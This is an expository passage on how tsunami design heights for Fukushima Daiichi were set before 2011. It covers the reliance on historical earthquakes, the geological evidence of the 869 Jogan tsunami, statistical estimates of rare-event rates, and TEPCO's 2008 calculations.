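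### What the factor of two covered

The society reported that design heights from its method were on average twice the historical heights. This apparent margin came from moving and tilting an earthquake of known size until it did the most harm at the site. Along the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate sinks beneath north-eastern Japan, engineers varied the fault's position, depth, orientation and direction of slip, but not the earthquake's magnitude. The society wrote that varying the other factors indirectly accounted for uncertainty in the magnitude.

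A rough formula in the same document, which engineers use to narrow down the list of historical tsunamis, shows how far a factor of two goes. It gives the largest local average height on a Pacific coast near the source as

log₁₀ H = 0.5 Mw − 3.3

with H in metres. For a magnitude of 7.9 this gives 4.5 metres, and for 9.0 it gives 15.8 metres. The formula ignores the depth of the sea and the shape of the coast, so the heights themselves are only indicative. The ratio between them is more informative. Doubling the height corresponds to an increase of 0.6 in magnitude, while going from 7.9 to 9.0 multiplies the height by 3.5. Even if the whole factor of two had been available to cover a larger earthquake, it would have fallen well short. Much of it was already needed for uncertainty about where and how an earthquake of the expected size would occur.

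The margin gave no protection against a tsunami from a source that engineers had left out, unless a source they had included produced an equally high tsunami at the site. The check against historical tsunamis could not reveal the omission either, because engineers could exclude any tsunami, however large, that had no recorded heights near the plant.

### How a few centuries of records filled the zones

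The society divided the Japan Trench and the southern Kuril Trench, which continues it to the north, into eight zones. It gave each zone the magnitude of its largest known earthquake, judged from the tsunami. These earthquakes date from 1677 to 1978 and range in magnitude from 7.7 to 8.6. For the zone off the Fukushima coast, the society used a magnitude 7.9 earthquake from 1938, which it modelled as 2.3 metres of slip on a fault 100 kilometres long and 60 wide. The 2011 rupture was about 500 kilometres long and 200 wide, and the slip reached some 50 metres in places.

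This choice rested on an explicit assumption that on coasts with repeated earthquakes, the largest one in each source region "would have already occurred". That is unlikely if the record is short and the largest earthquakes are rare. Suppose each of the eight zones can produce an earthquake larger than any in its record, with a return period of 1,000 years. The chance that a given zone had one between 1677 and 2002 is 1 − 0.999^325, or 28%. On average, nearly six of the eight zones would have had none in that period.

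A defence in Japan had recently failed for this reason. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) describes how towns on the island of Okushiri built a sea wall 4.5 metres high after a tsunami in 1983. Ten years later another tsunami overtopped it, and flooding reached 11 metres.

The society also used the historical record to decide which kinds of earthquake to assign to each zone. Near the axis of a trench, a fault can slip slowly and raise a far larger tsunami than the shaking suggests. One of these *tsunami earthquakes* struck the Sanriku coast, north of Fukushima, in 1896. The tsunami reached 38 metres and killed 22,000 people. The society placed large sources near the trench north of Fukushima, based on the earthquakes of 1896 and 1933, and south of it, based on the earthquake of 1677, but none off Fukushima itself. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation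 of Safety of Wave Sources* explains that no tsunami had happened in that area before, so there was no source model for it. A government panel judged in 2002 that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and when TEPCO tried a source off Fukushima in 2008, it calculated a height of 15.7 metres. The simulations could therefore produce a tsunami as high as the one in 2011 once engineers supplied a source in the right place.

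The same reliance on precedent limited the assumed length of a rupture. For the Nankai Trough, off south-western Japan, the society told engineers to allow for neighbouring segments breaking together, as they had in 1707. It did not tell them to do this for the Japan Trench, where the longest fault in its table is 210 kilometres long.

The written record went back further than 1677. Synolakis and Kânoğlu point out that a 1974 Soviet catalogue listed the Jogan earthquake of 869 at about magnitude 8.6, gave its tsunami one of the highest intensities in Japan, and cited 19 earlier studies of it. The catalogue also included a tsunami of equal intensity in 1611. Neither earthquake set the magnitude of a zone in the 2002 method. Engineers had few recorded tsunami heights from events that old to fit a fault to, and a method that depends on such fitting will tend to favour recent earthquakes over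 older and possibly larger ones.

### The design heights at Fukushima Daiichi

Official heights at the plant are relative to Onahama Peil (O.P.), the reference level of the nearby port of Onahama. According to the IAEA, this level is 0.727 metres below mean sea level, so a point's height in O.P. is about 0.7 metres more than its height above mean sea level.

| Date | Basis | Height above O.P. | Height above mean sea level |
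|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1972 | Tsunami from Chile, 1960 | 3.1 m | 2.4 m |
| 2002 | The society's method | 5.4–5.7 m | 4.7–5.0 m |
| 2009 | Same method, newer sea-bed and tide data | 5.4–6.1 m | 4.7–5.4 m |
| 2011 | Flood level around Units 1 to 4 | 11.5–15.5 m | 10.8–14.8 m |

TEPCO gives the first figure as 3.122 metres, from the Chilean tsunami, which was the most severe in the local record when the company applied for a licence. The 2002 result was a little under twice as high, close to the society's average. That was higher than the ground beside the seawater pumps (O.P. +4 metres), so TEPCO raised the pumps and made buildings more watertight. The ground around the reactors of Units 1 to 4, at O.P. +10 metres, still appeared to be more than 4 metres above the water.

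At the Onagawa plant, farther north, the estimate before 2011 was 13.6 metres, and the tsunami reached 13.8 metres on the slope in front of the main buildings. Synolakis and Kânoğlu find no explanation for such different design conditions at plants so close together. The earthquake catalogue probably explains part of the difference, because the great near-trench earthquakes of 1896 and 1933 happened off the coast north of Onagawa. An estimate based on the largest known earthquakes will be much better where a very large one has already occurred.

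### Could the Japan Trench produce a magnitude 9 earthquake?

A theory of why some plate boundaries produce larger earthquakes than others also supported the society's magnitudes. In 1980 the seismologists Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori compared the world's subduction zones, where one plate sinks beneath another. They found that the largest earthquakes had occurred where the sinking plate was young and the plates were converging fast, as off Chile. A young plate is warm and buoyant, so it presses hard against the plate above and the two lock together, while an old plate is cold and dense and should sink more freely. Because the plate beneath north-eastern Japan is about 130 million years old, many seismologists concluded that the boundary there could not produce a magnitude 9 earthquake.

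The comparison rested on roughly a century of measurements, but a subduction zone may go several centuries between its greatest earthquakes. A zone could therefore look incapable of a magnitude 9 earthquake simply because it hadn't had one recently.

In December 2004, a magnitude 9.1 earthquake ruptured about 1,200 kilometres of the plate boundary off Sumatra and the Andaman Islands. The sinking plate there is fairly old and the convergence slow, so the theory relating maximum magnitude to plate age and convergence speed had implied a limit of around 8. In 2007, Seth Stein and Emile Okal re-examined this relationship with newer data on plate ages and speeds and found it much weaker than it had seemed. Robert McCaffrey argued in papers of 2007 and 2008 that the earthquake record was too short to rule out a magnitude 9 earthquake at any subduction zone.

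Other evidence also suggested that a larger earthquake was possible off Japan. The Pacific plate moves beneath northern Honshu at about 8 centimetres a year, or 26 metres between 1677 and 2002. The 1938 earthquake off Fukushima released 2.3 metres of that in its zone. Either most of the remaining movement had occurred without earthquakes, as the older theory suggested, or strain was building up for a larger one. Satellite measurements before 2011 showed that the plate's motion was compressing northern Honshu, as expected if the boundary was at least partly locked. But stations on land provided little information about the part of the boundary nearest the trench, far offshore.

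Seismologists can also extrapolate from smaller earthquakes. In most regions, earthquakes become about ten times rarer for each increase of 1 in magnitude, a pattern called the Gutenberg–Richter relation. Six of the society's eight zones had produced an earthquake of at least magnitude 8 since 1677, or about one every 54 years along the whole length of the two trenches. If the pattern held at higher magnitudes, an earthquake of magnitude 9 would occur there about once in 540 years. This estimate is crude, because the table lists only the largest earthquake in each zone, which lowers the rate, while magnitudes judged from tsunamis tend to exceed those from seismic waves, which raises it. The pattern must also stop at some magnitude, because no fault is infinitely long. In a rival model, the *characteristic earthquake*, each segment of a fault has its own maximum magnitude, related to the segment's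 length. The society's zones resemble this model, but the historical record could not show which model was right.

This evidence did not prove before 2011 that the Japan Trench would produce a magnitude 9 earthquake, but a nuclear plant's designers need to show that such an earthquake is unlikely enough to exclude. Suppose a seismologist thought there was a 10% chance that the trench could produce one, and that if it could, the return period would be 1,000 years. The annual probability would be 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000, which equals the target that many regulators set for natural hazards. To leave the possibility out of the design basis, an engineer would have needed to be more than 90% sure that the older theory was right, and there was little reason to be that sure after the Sumatra earthquake.

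Synolakis and Kânoğlu conclude that the new knowledge about maximum magnitudes did not change nuclear practice in Japan. TEPCO's 2009 update supports their conclusion, since it used newer data on the sea bed and the tides but kept the 2002 method. Official forecasts had the same limitation. A 2009 report on the national seismic hazard maps gave a 99% chance within 30 years of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off Miyagi, the prefecture north of Fukushima, and an 80–90% chance of one of about 7.7 close to where the 2011 earthquake began. The forecasters expected an earthquake in roughly the right place, but with around a hundredth of the energy of the 2011 earthquake.

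### The method after 2011

The Japan Society of Civil Engineers revised its procedure after the accident. In *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016), its nuclear committee accepts that the society's engineers and researchers failed to foresee the size of the earthquake and tsunami. It explains that they had used the largest recorded tsunami as a benchmark because the science was still developing, and had assumed that engineers would add new knowledge as it appeared. However, the 2002 text set no schedule or trigger for such additions, and its method required engineers to take maximum magnitudes from the historical record. The committee now considers the information about past tsunamis insufficient and wants probabilistic as well as deterministic analysis. It also suggests that failing to prepare for a tsunami above the design height may have been an even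 greater failing than the low estimate.

In the new edition, engineers still start with a standard fault, run many simulations and select the worst result, but they now also vary the fault's length, width and amount of slip, and therefore its magnitude. They should consider whether several zones could rupture together, and whether the shallow part of the boundary near the trench could slip together with the deeper part, as they did in 2011. They should also draw on great earthquakes elsewhere, look for tsunami deposits where necessary, and consider landslides and volcanoes as sources. The society does not present any of this as a minimum standard, and it leaves users to set the conditions for each site and take responsibility for any resulting harm.

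The IAEA's 2025 handbook on tsunami hazards still presents the society's 2002 flowchart as its model for deterministic analysis, including the limits on K and κ and the check against historical heights. But the handbook differs on the two points that mattered most at Fukushima. Analysts have to consider plate boundaries and active submarine faults as possible sources even where no earthquake is on record. They should also combine worldwide earthquake records with measurements of plate speed to set an upper limit on magnitude, because historical data alone cannot establish one.

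The handbook suggests estimating a source's maximum magnitude from the greatest length of fault that could rupture at once. Along a continuous plate boundary, that length depends on where the analyst expects a rupture to stop. If the evidence for a stopping point is that past earthquakes ended there, the estimate again depends on a few centuries of records. The 2011 rupture ran through several of the zones that the society had treated as separate.

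## Finding older earthquakes, tsunamis and floods in sediments

A tsunami that crosses a beach picks up sand and drops it inland. If the sand lands in a marsh, mud and peat soon cover it, and the pale layer of sand, called a *tsunami deposit*, can last in the dark soil for thousands of years. On the plains north of Fukushima Daiichi, geologists have found deposits much older than the earthquakes of 1677 to 1978 that set the magnitudes in the 2002 design method. Okamura (2012), in *Reconstruction of the 869 Jogan tsunami and lessons from the 2011 Tohoku earthquake*, considers Japan's written accounts good enough to judge an earthquake's size only from about 1603, whereas the sediments cover several thousand years.

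### The court chronicle

In July 869 the Jogan earthquake, named after the era in which it happened, struck Mutsu province in north-eastern Japan. The imperial court's chronicle, the *Nihon Sandai Jitsuroku*, describes people unable to stand, towers collapsing, and a sea that rushed over towns and villages and killed about 1,000 people. Sawai, Fujii and colleagues (2008), in *Marine incursions of the past 1500 years and evidence of tsunamis*, point out that a gap in the area's written records began a few decades later and lasted until the early 1600s. A tsunami during that gap could have gone unrecorded.

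The chronicle contains no water heights, but seismologists still estimated a magnitude from it, partly by comparison with modern earthquakes in the region. *Assessing the magnitude of the 869 Jogan tsunami using sedimentary deposits* (Sugawara, Goto and colleagues, 2012) lists estimates of 8.6 from 1951 and 8.5 from 1970. Both were slightly higher than the magnitude geologists had settled on by 2010.

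### Finding and identifying the sand

In the late 1980s geologists began digging in the rice paddies of the Sendai Plain, about 80 kilometres north of the plant. The paddies occupy former marshes between old beach ridges, where sediment builds up with little disturbance. Early teams dug trenches, while later ones mostly used corers and the geoslicer, a flat tray that they push into the ground, close with a shutter plate and pull out with an undisturbed slice of soil inside.

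In 2001 Koji Minoura's group at Tohoku University described three layers of sand beneath the plain. The layers were 2 to 15 centimetres thick, lay about 40 centimetres apart and reached more than 4 kilometres inland, becoming thinner and finer with distance from the coast. The mud around them contained freshwater diatoms (single-celled algae with glassy shells), but most of the diatoms in the sand were species from salt or brackish water, so the sand had come from the shore.

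Rivers and storms can also spread sand across a plain. Around Sendai, river floods are more frequent than storm surges, so Sugawara and colleagues favour layers that continue over long distances and sites well away from rivers. Storm surges are harder to rule out, because they bring the same beach sand and diatoms as tsunamis do. Sawai and colleagues therefore chose Suijin-numa, a small coastal lake with hills around it, almost no inflow from streams and about 700 metres of beach ridges between it and the sea. The highest tide since 1934 came during a storm in 1980 and stayed more than a metre below the crest of the beach. The lake bed contained three layers of marine sand. The middle layer had several beds, each coarse at the bottom and fine at the top, as a series of long waves would leave. The thin uppermost layer might come from a tsunami in 1611 or a storm surge in 1648.

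On flat ground, a storm can flood as far inland as a tsunami, so the distance a sand layer extends inland can be a poor guide to which one left it, though many geologists had relied on it. In *Are inundation limit and maximum extent of sand useful for differentiating tsunamis and storms?*, Watanabe, Goto and colleagues simulated both on the Sendai Plain and found that surges from hypothetical typhoons flooded farther inland than the 2011 tsunami. A layer's internal structure and the species in it are therefore more useful than its extent for identifying its source.

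*Reexamination of Great Earthquakes along the Japan Trench Based on Geological Analysis* (Kusumoto, 2018) uses such evidence to attribute five sandy layers in a lowland in Minamisoma, Fukushima Prefecture, to tsunamis and two to storms. All seven formed in the past 3,800 years. Both storm layers formed within 200 years after a tsunami, perhaps because the tsunami had broken down the dunes that normally kept storms out. Counting all seven layers as tsunamis would have overestimated the tsunami rate by 40%.

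### Dating the layers and mapping them

A plant stops taking in carbon when it dies, and half of its remaining radioactive carbon-14 then decays every 5,730 years. Geologists measure what remains in leaves and seeds just below and just above a sand layer, which gives an earliest and a latest date for the tsunami. The choice of sample matters because a flood can bury old wood together with fresh leaves. Even a good date is usually uncertain by a century or more. Radiocarbon dating placed the uppermost of Minoura's three layers between AD 790 and 950, the second between 140 BC and AD 150, and the third between about 910 and 670 BC.

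Volcanic ash can narrow the range of possible dates. The Towada volcano erupted in 915 and covered much of north-eastern Japan with a thin white layer of ash, which geologists recognise by its chemistry. On the Sendai Plain, the ash lies just above a widespread sheet of sand. The chronicle describes only one great tsunami shortly before 915, so the match between the sand and the tsunami of 869 is secure, but the older layers have no such marker.

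Minoura's group estimated from these dates that large tsunamis struck every 800 to 1,100 years. By 2001, more than 1,100 years had passed since the last one, and the group warned that the possibility of another was high.

The Geological Survey of Japan extended the search from 2004, and its teams had examined 399 locations along 180 kilometres of coast by 2010, according to *Challenges of anticipating the 2011 Tohoku earthquake and tsunami using coastal geology* (2012). They traced the Jogan sand at least 1.5 kilometres inland in several lowlands. In one lowland they also found that the land had sunk during the earthquake, which helps to locate the fault. Their dates suggested shorter intervals between tsunamis, of 500 to 800 years.

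Geologists mapping the sand also need to know where the old shoreline was. Rivers have built the Sendai Plain outwards by about a kilometre since 869, so a layer that ends 4 kilometres from today's beach ended only about 3 kilometres from the sea when the tsunami left it. Geologists locate the old shore from the ages of the beach ridges, but they do not fully agree on the result. Sugawara and colleagues put the inner edge of the sand 2 to 3 kilometres from the plain's old shore, while the modellers who estimated the earthquake's size used distances of up to 4 kilometres.

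### Fitting an earthquake to the map

To work out what kind of earthquake could have left the sand, modellers assumed a fault, calculated the tsunami it would cause and checked whether the water reached the mapped deposits. In *Fault model of the unusual AD 869 earthquake off Miyagi, Japan*, Satake, Sawai and colleagues tried several kinds of earthquake, including ones like those of 1896 and 1933. Only a rupture about 100 kilometres wide on the plate boundary sent water far enough across both the Sendai Plain and the neighbouring Ishinomaki Plain. The rupture needed 7 metres of slip, or 10 metres if the fault lay deeper.

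Sand from those two plains could not show how far south the rupture had extended, but another team later found Jogan sand at Ukedo, a few kilometres north of Fukushima Daiichi. Namegaya, Satake and Yamaki (2010) used the Ukedo find to compare six faults in *Numerical simulation of the AD 869 Jogan tsunami in Ishinomaki and Sendai plains*. They first removed breakwaters and reclaimed land from the digital map and restored the old coastline as well as they could. The table gives their results, in kilometres from the old shore, for one line of survey points in each area.

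| | Ishinomaki | Sendai | Ukedo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innermost sand | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Flood from 100 km fault, 10 m slip | 3.4 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Flood from the same fault, 50 km farther south | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Flood from 200 km fault, 7 m slip | 3.0 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Flood from the same fault, deeper | 3.8 | 3.9 | 1.5 |

The shorter fault could account for the sand in the north or in the south, but not in both. The longer one came close to accounting for the sand everywhere. With a rock stiffness of 4 × 10¹⁰ newtons per square metre, its seismic moment is 5.6 × 10²¹ newton-metres, which corresponds to a magnitude of 8.4. TEPCO had an earlier version of this model before 2011 but did not raise the plant's defences.

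The comparison could rule out earthquakes that were too small, but not ones that were too large. Namegaya and colleagues divided each simulated flood distance by the distance to the innermost sand and counted any ratio above 1 as 1. A magnitude 9 earthquake that flooded the whole plain would therefore have received a perfect score. The modellers chose a fault close to the smallest that fit the sand deposits, and called the result "8.4 or larger".

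The modelled fault length was also a minimum. North of Ishinomaki the coast is steep and rocky, with few marshes and no layer of Towada ash, so geologists had little chance of recognising Jogan sand. Surveys of the few lowlands there mostly found disturbed soil or no sediment of the right age. The modellers did not consider a rupture as long as the one in 2011 because they had no evidence of one.

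Okamura, who directed the research centre involved, defends this caution by arguing that the authorities would have ignored a larger estimate without clear evidence behind it. He may be right about the authorities. But while reporting the smallest earthquake that fits the evidence makes sense for a geologist who wants to be sure that one happened, the builder of a sea wall needs to know the largest one that the evidence allows.

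### How far the sand travelled in 2011

The 2011 tsunami crossed the same plains and left its own sand. For the first time, geologists could compare how far the sand reached with how far the water reached in a place where they had already reconstructed an ancient tsunami.

For *Inland-limit of the tsunami deposit associated with the 2011 Off-Tohoku Earthquake*, Shishikura, Fujiwara and colleagues (2012) dug small pits along 15 lines across the two plains between April and June 2011. On the eight most reliable lines, sand reached only 62–83% as far inland as the water, which continued for another 0.7 to 1.9 kilometres. Mud went farther than sand, reaching 71–96% as far as the water. On one line near Sendai airport, the sand ended 3.1 kilometres from the shore, the mud at 4.5 and the water at about 5. The gap might have been wider without an embanked motorway, which probably held back the water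 in places.

Sand settles as soon as the current slows, while fine mud stays suspended. The supply of sand was also limited, because most of it lay within about a kilometre of the shore. Where the flood did not reach far inland, the sand extended nearly to the flood's limit. Mud extended farther inland than sand in four of the eight areas covered in *Sedimentary diversity of the 2011 Tohoku-oki tsunami deposits*. The gap between the sand's limit and the flood's limit therefore varies, and analysts cannot apply one percentage everywhere.

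Future geologists will also be unable to recognise much of the outermost sand. Goto (2011), in *Geological survey results at Sendai Plain, Japan after the 2011 Tohoku-oki tsunami*, reports less than a millimetre of sand near the limit of the flood, and considers layers thinner than half a centimetre very difficult to identify in old sediments. Sugawara and colleagues calculate that if geologists could recognise only layers thicker than that, the 2011 deposit would appear to end at 62% of the distance the flood reached inland.

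Models that assumed the Jogan tsunami reached only as far as its sand therefore underestimated the flooding. If the 2011 ratios of flood distance to sand distance also apply to 869, a sand sheet that ends 3 kilometres from the old shore implies that the water reached 3.6 to 4.8 kilometres inland. Modellers knew before 2011 that sand marks the minimum extent of a flood, but they had no measurements from these plains to estimate how much farther the water went.

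To improve on estimates based on the edge of the sand, *Reexamination of the A.D. 869 Jogan earthquake size from tsunami deposit distribution* (Namegaya and Satake, 2014) used the depth and speed of the water that left the innermost sand. In a simulation of the 2011 tsunami, the water there was about 1 metre deep and moving at 0.6 metres a second. Namegaya and Satake then looked for faults that would have produced the same depth and speed at the innermost Jogan sand. The rupture had to be at least 200 kilometres long, with a magnitude of at least 8.6. This doubles the seismic moment of the earlier model, though the threshold depends on how rough they assumed the ground to be.

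Kusumoto simulated the movement of the sand itself, including several grain sizes and the effect of coastal forest. He concluded that the Jogan earthquake was in the magnitude 9 class but slightly smaller than the 2011 earthquake. His method uses the thickness of the sand as well as its extent, but it depends on the height of the beach ridges in 869, which nobody can measure directly.

Researchers disagree about whether the evidence available before 2011 was good enough to forecast the size of that year's earthquake. Shishikura, Sawai and Namegaya (2011), in *Reconstruction of the 869 Jogan earthquake, the predecessor of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake*, conclude that it was, though the timing could not be forecast. Sugawara and colleagues conclude that it was not, because a Jogan earthquake of magnitude 8.4 would have released only about a tenth of the energy of the 2011 earthquake. They also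 suggest that the 2011 earthquake may have been the larger of the two. The evidence on magnitude better supports the second view. But the simulated Jogan flood on the Sendai Plain ended close to where the water stopped in 2011, so geologists had already identified most of the ground at risk there.

### Three tsunamis in 3,000 years

Three large tsunamis in about 3,000 years suggest a rate of about 1 in 1,000 a year, but with so few events, the true rate could be quite different.

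If the tsunamis occur independently at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% interval for the expected number in 3,000 years runs from 0.62, at which three or more tsunamis would have a 2.5% chance, to 8.77, at which three or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. Dividing both by 3,000 gives an annual rate between about 1 in 4,850 and about 1 in 340.

The chance of at least one event in 50 years is 1 − e^(−50r), where r is the annual rate. This is 4.9% at the central estimate, and 1% and 14% at the ends of the interval.

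Even this wide range would have been useful to a designer. If tsunamis of this size had an annual probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected number in 3,000 years would be 0.3, and the chance of three or more would be 0.4%. The layers are therefore strong evidence that such tsunamis occur more often than once in 10,000 years, the rate that many regulators accept for a design basis.

The estimate changes a little with the choice of record. Kusumoto's five tsunamis in 3,800 years give a central rate of one every 760 years and a 2% to 14% chance of a tsunami within 50 years. Adding the 1611 tsunami to Minoura's three gives a central rate of one every 750 years. The small number of events creates more uncertainty here than the choice of layers.

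### Adding the layers to a gauge record

A sand layer shows that the water rose above a certain height, but not by how much. If centuries passed without a layer, the water probably stayed below that height. Statisticians call such data *censored observations*, and an analyst can combine them with gauge readings in a single fit.

Let G(x) be the generalised extreme value distribution for a year's highest water level, and g(x) its probability density. Suppose that a gauge has recorded annual maxima x₁, x₂ and so on. Suppose also that the sediments cover h earlier years, that water above a height u leaves a recognisable layer, and that there are k layers, each from a different year. The likelihood, which is proportional to the probability of all this evidence for given parameters, is

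L = g(x₁) g(x₂) … × G(u)^(h−k) × [1 − G(u)]^k

Each gauge reading enters L at its exact value, each year without a layer contributes the probability of staying below u, and each layer contributes the probability of exceeding u. If a model shows that a flood reached between a and b metres, the analyst replaces that layer's factor with G(b) − G(a). The analyst then chooses the location, scale and shape parameters that maximize L.

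The old events mainly affect the estimate of the shape parameter ξ, which a short gauge record can hardly determine. On the hypothetical coast with μ = 3 metres and σ = 1 metre, the expected number of floods above 10 metres in 3,000 years is 0.02 with ξ = −0.1, 2.7 with ξ = 0, about 15 with ξ = 0.1 and about 37 with ξ = 0.2. If the sediment from those 3,000 years contained three layers from such floods, that result would be more than 1,000 times as probable with ξ = 0 as with any of the other values.

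This precision depends on knowing u. The next table shows the shape that best predicts three layers, and the resulting 10,000-year level, for different values of u.

| Height that leaves a layer | Shape ξ that predicts about three layers | 10,000-year level |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m | −0.1 | 9.0 m |
| 10 m | 0 | 12.2 m |
| 13 m | 0.1 | 18.1 m |

An error in the estimated water height needed to leave a layer thus produces a larger error in the design level. On the Sendai Plain, the sand stopped short of the edge of the flood, so an analyst who treats the two limits as the same will tend to choose too low a value of u and too light a tail.

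Where great earthquakes need a separate curve from moderate ones, sediment layers may be the only data for that curve. Adding geological evidence can lower a hazard estimate as well as raise it. In Joyse and colleagues' study of coastal floods, it gave the distribution a thinner tail than observations alone had implied.

### Cascadia, Sumatra and a river in South Dakota

The Cascadia subduction zone runs about 1,000 kilometres from northern California to Vancouver Island. Written records there cover little more than two centuries and contain no great earthquake. Some seismologists thought that the plates slid past each other without causing one. In 1987 the geologist Brian Atwater described marsh soils on the Washington coast that had suddenly dropped below the tide, some of them covered by a sheet of sand. Tree rings later showed that cedars in the drowned forests had died between the growing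 seasons of 1699 and 1700.

The size and exact date of the Cascadia earthquake came from Japanese records. Villagers in Japan had recorded a tsunami in January 1700 without feeling an earthquake before it. In 1996 Kenji Satake and colleagues calculated that the tsunami had started at Cascadia on the evening of 26 January, and its height in Japan implied a magnitude of about 9. Sand along the American coast could not have established the earthquake's size, because radiocarbon dating cannot distinguish one rupture of the whole zone from several smaller ones a few years or decades apart.

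Earthquakes can also set off underwater avalanches, which leave layers of sediment on the deep sea floor. In a 2012 study, Chris Goldfinger and colleagues counted 19 such layers laid down along most of Cascadia over about 10,000 years. If each marks one great earthquake, the 95% interval for the annual rate is about 1 in 870 to 1 in 340, far narrower than the interval from three events. Other geologists doubt that an earthquake caused every layer, or that layers matched across hundreds of kilometres always came from the same event.

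The Sumatra earthquake of 2004 also looked unprecedented in the written record. Within four years, geologists had found older sand sheets beneath the one left by the 2004 tsunami, both on Phra Thong Island in Thailand and in Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra. The most recent earlier tsunami of similar size had struck about 600 years before. The deposits were shallow and lay in ordinary coastal marshes, so a survey before 2004 could probably have found them.

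A cave on the coast of Aceh later provided a much longer record, with at least 11 tsunamis between 7,400 and 2,900 years ago. The average interval was about 450 years, but at times several tsunamis struck within a century, and one gap lasted more than 2,000 years, so a 2,000-year record from that gap would have contained no tsunamis.

Rivers leave similar evidence. During a flood, sand and silt settle where the water is slack, such as in caves and at the mouths of side valleys. The height of these deposits marks a minimum water level, from which engineers can calculate the flow. In 1972 a flood in the Black Hills of South Dakota killed at least 238 people, and many of its peak flows were at least ten times larger than any other flow the gauges had recorded. The US Geological Survey studied deposits in the canyons, some more than 2,000 years old, and reported in 2011 that floods as large as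 the one in 1972, and some much larger, had happened before on most of the creeks. Adding these floods to the gauge records substantially reduced the uncertainty of the frequency estimates. The rock walls of a canyon change little in 2,000 years, so analysts can estimate the size of an old flood there better than on a coastal plain whose shoreline has moved.

### How far the layers can be trusted

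Erosion and farming destroy deposits, and some tsunamis leave none. Sugawara and colleagues note that the 2011 tsunami flooded most of the places where geologists had searched for Jogan sand, but they had found it in only about half. Missed events make the estimated rate too low. If only half of the large tsunamis around Sendai left a lasting layer, the true rate is closer to 1 in 500 per year than to 1 in 1,000. Geologists can reduce the problem by comparing many sites, since a plough or a river is unlikely to remove the same layer from all of them.

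Mud may show where a flood extended beyond the sand it deposited. Goto, Chague-Goff and colleagues (2011), in *New insights of tsunami hazard from the 2011 Tohoku-oki event*, traced mud to the limit of the 2011 flood and found high concentrations of chloride from seawater in it. They suggest looking for chemical traces and microfossils beyond the last sand in older deposits. Rain can wash salt out of soil over the centuries, so the microfossils may last longer.

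Dating errors add less uncertainty to the estimated rate than the small number of events does. The date of Minoura's oldest layer is uncertain by about 120 years either way, or 4% of the record, whereas the small count leaves a 14-fold range in the rate. Dates matter more when geologists use them to match layers between distant sites. If they mistake two tsunamis 50 years apart for one, they will infer a single long rupture and overestimate the magnitude.

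Clustering is a more serious difficulty because the Poisson calculation assumes that events are independent. If tsunamis come in groups, as the cave in Aceh suggests, three layers give less information than three independent events would, and the confidence interval is wider than 1 in 4,850 to 1 in 340. If they are more regular than chance, a long quiet period means that another is more likely soon. Suppose that the times between tsunamis average 1,000 years with a standard deviation of 300 and follow a log-normal distribution. By 2011, 1,142 years after the Jogan earthquake, the chance of another in the next 50 years would have been about 17%, compared with 5% under the Poisson assumption. Three layers are too few to show which pattern applies.

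The size of the old events remains the weakest part of the evidence. The newest work on it, published by Pizer and colleagues in February 2025, uses sediments from the Japan Trench rather than the coast. According to a summary on the science website Sciworthy, they found deformed sediment from the 869 earthquake and at least six more layers with similar deformation below it. They interpret each as the result of an earthquake in which the slip reached the trench, as it did in 2011. If they are right about 869, the magnitude 8.4 model left out part of the rupture, because the top of its fault lay 15 kilometres below the sea floor. The older layers have not been dated yet, so they show that such earthquakes recur but not how often.

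## Fukushima Daiichi: the warnings before 2011 and how they were handled

In 2008 TEPCO's engineers twice calculated that a tsunami could rise far above the official tsunami height for Fukushima Daiichi. They based one calculation on an earthquake that a government committee considered possible anywhere along the Japan Trench, and the other on a geologists' model of the Jogan earthquake of 869. Accounts of the accident often merge the two calculations, although the evidence was different and the resulting heights were very different.

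### The 2002 evaluation and the 2006 paper

In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, published a long-term evaluation of the Japan Trench. Its committee concluded that a tsunami earthquake like the one of 1896 could happen anywhere near the trench between northern Sanriku and Boso, a stretch of about 800 kilometres that includes the sea off Fukushima. According to *2021(Ju)342* (2022), a Supreme Court of Japan judgment on the accident, the committee estimated the chance of such an earthquake at about 20% within 30 years and 30% within 50. It expected a tsunami magnitude, a measure based on wave height, of about 8.2.

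Those chances apply to the whole stretch and imply one such earthquake about every 134 years. Each would rupture some 200 kilometres, so any given part of the trench would rupture about once in 540 years. Not every rupture off Fukushima would flood the plant's main site, because the height of the water depends on exactly where and how the fault slips. But the rupture rate is nearly 20 times the 1 in 10,000 a year that many regulators use. Even an engineer who gave the committee only a 20% chance of being right would have had to expect such an earthquake off Fukushima about once in 2,700 years.

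The evidence for the committee's view was thin. The Tokyo High Court later concluded that the committee had treated the trench as one zone because it could not rule out any part, and had little positive evidence for each part. In March 2003 the Headquarters itself rated the reliability of both the location and the probability as somewhat low, according to *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (Maeda, 2025), a legal commentary on the later criminal case. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) had taken the opposite view five months before the evaluation, when it placed no tsunami source in the trench off Fukushima. TEPCO kept using the JSCE's method and waited for the JSCE to consider the evaluation in a study of probabilistic methods that began in 2003.

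TEPCO's engineers published a trial of such a method at a nuclear engineering conference in July 2006. Reuters reported in March 2011 that the paper's most pessimistic assumptions gave about a 10% chance that a tsunami would test or overrun the plant's defences within 50 years. That is about 1 in 475 a year. TEPCO describes the paper as a trial of a method still under development, and did not use the result to set a design height.

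In September 2006 the government revised its guide to seismic design. The new guide required plants to withstand any tsunami that designers could reasonably expect during their operation, even an extremely rare one. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), ordered the owners of existing plants to check them against the guide, a process called the *back-check*. TEPCO therefore had to decide whether the earthquake in the 2002 evaluation belonged in its design basis.

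### Two calculations with different sources

According to Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter in a ten-year review of the accident, TEPCO's civil engineers decided around December 2007 to include it. An affiliated company took the fault model of the 1896 earthquake, placed it near the trench off Fukushima, and varied its details as the JSCE method required. In the spring of 2008 the company reported a highest water level of 15.707 metres above O.P., the plant's reference level.

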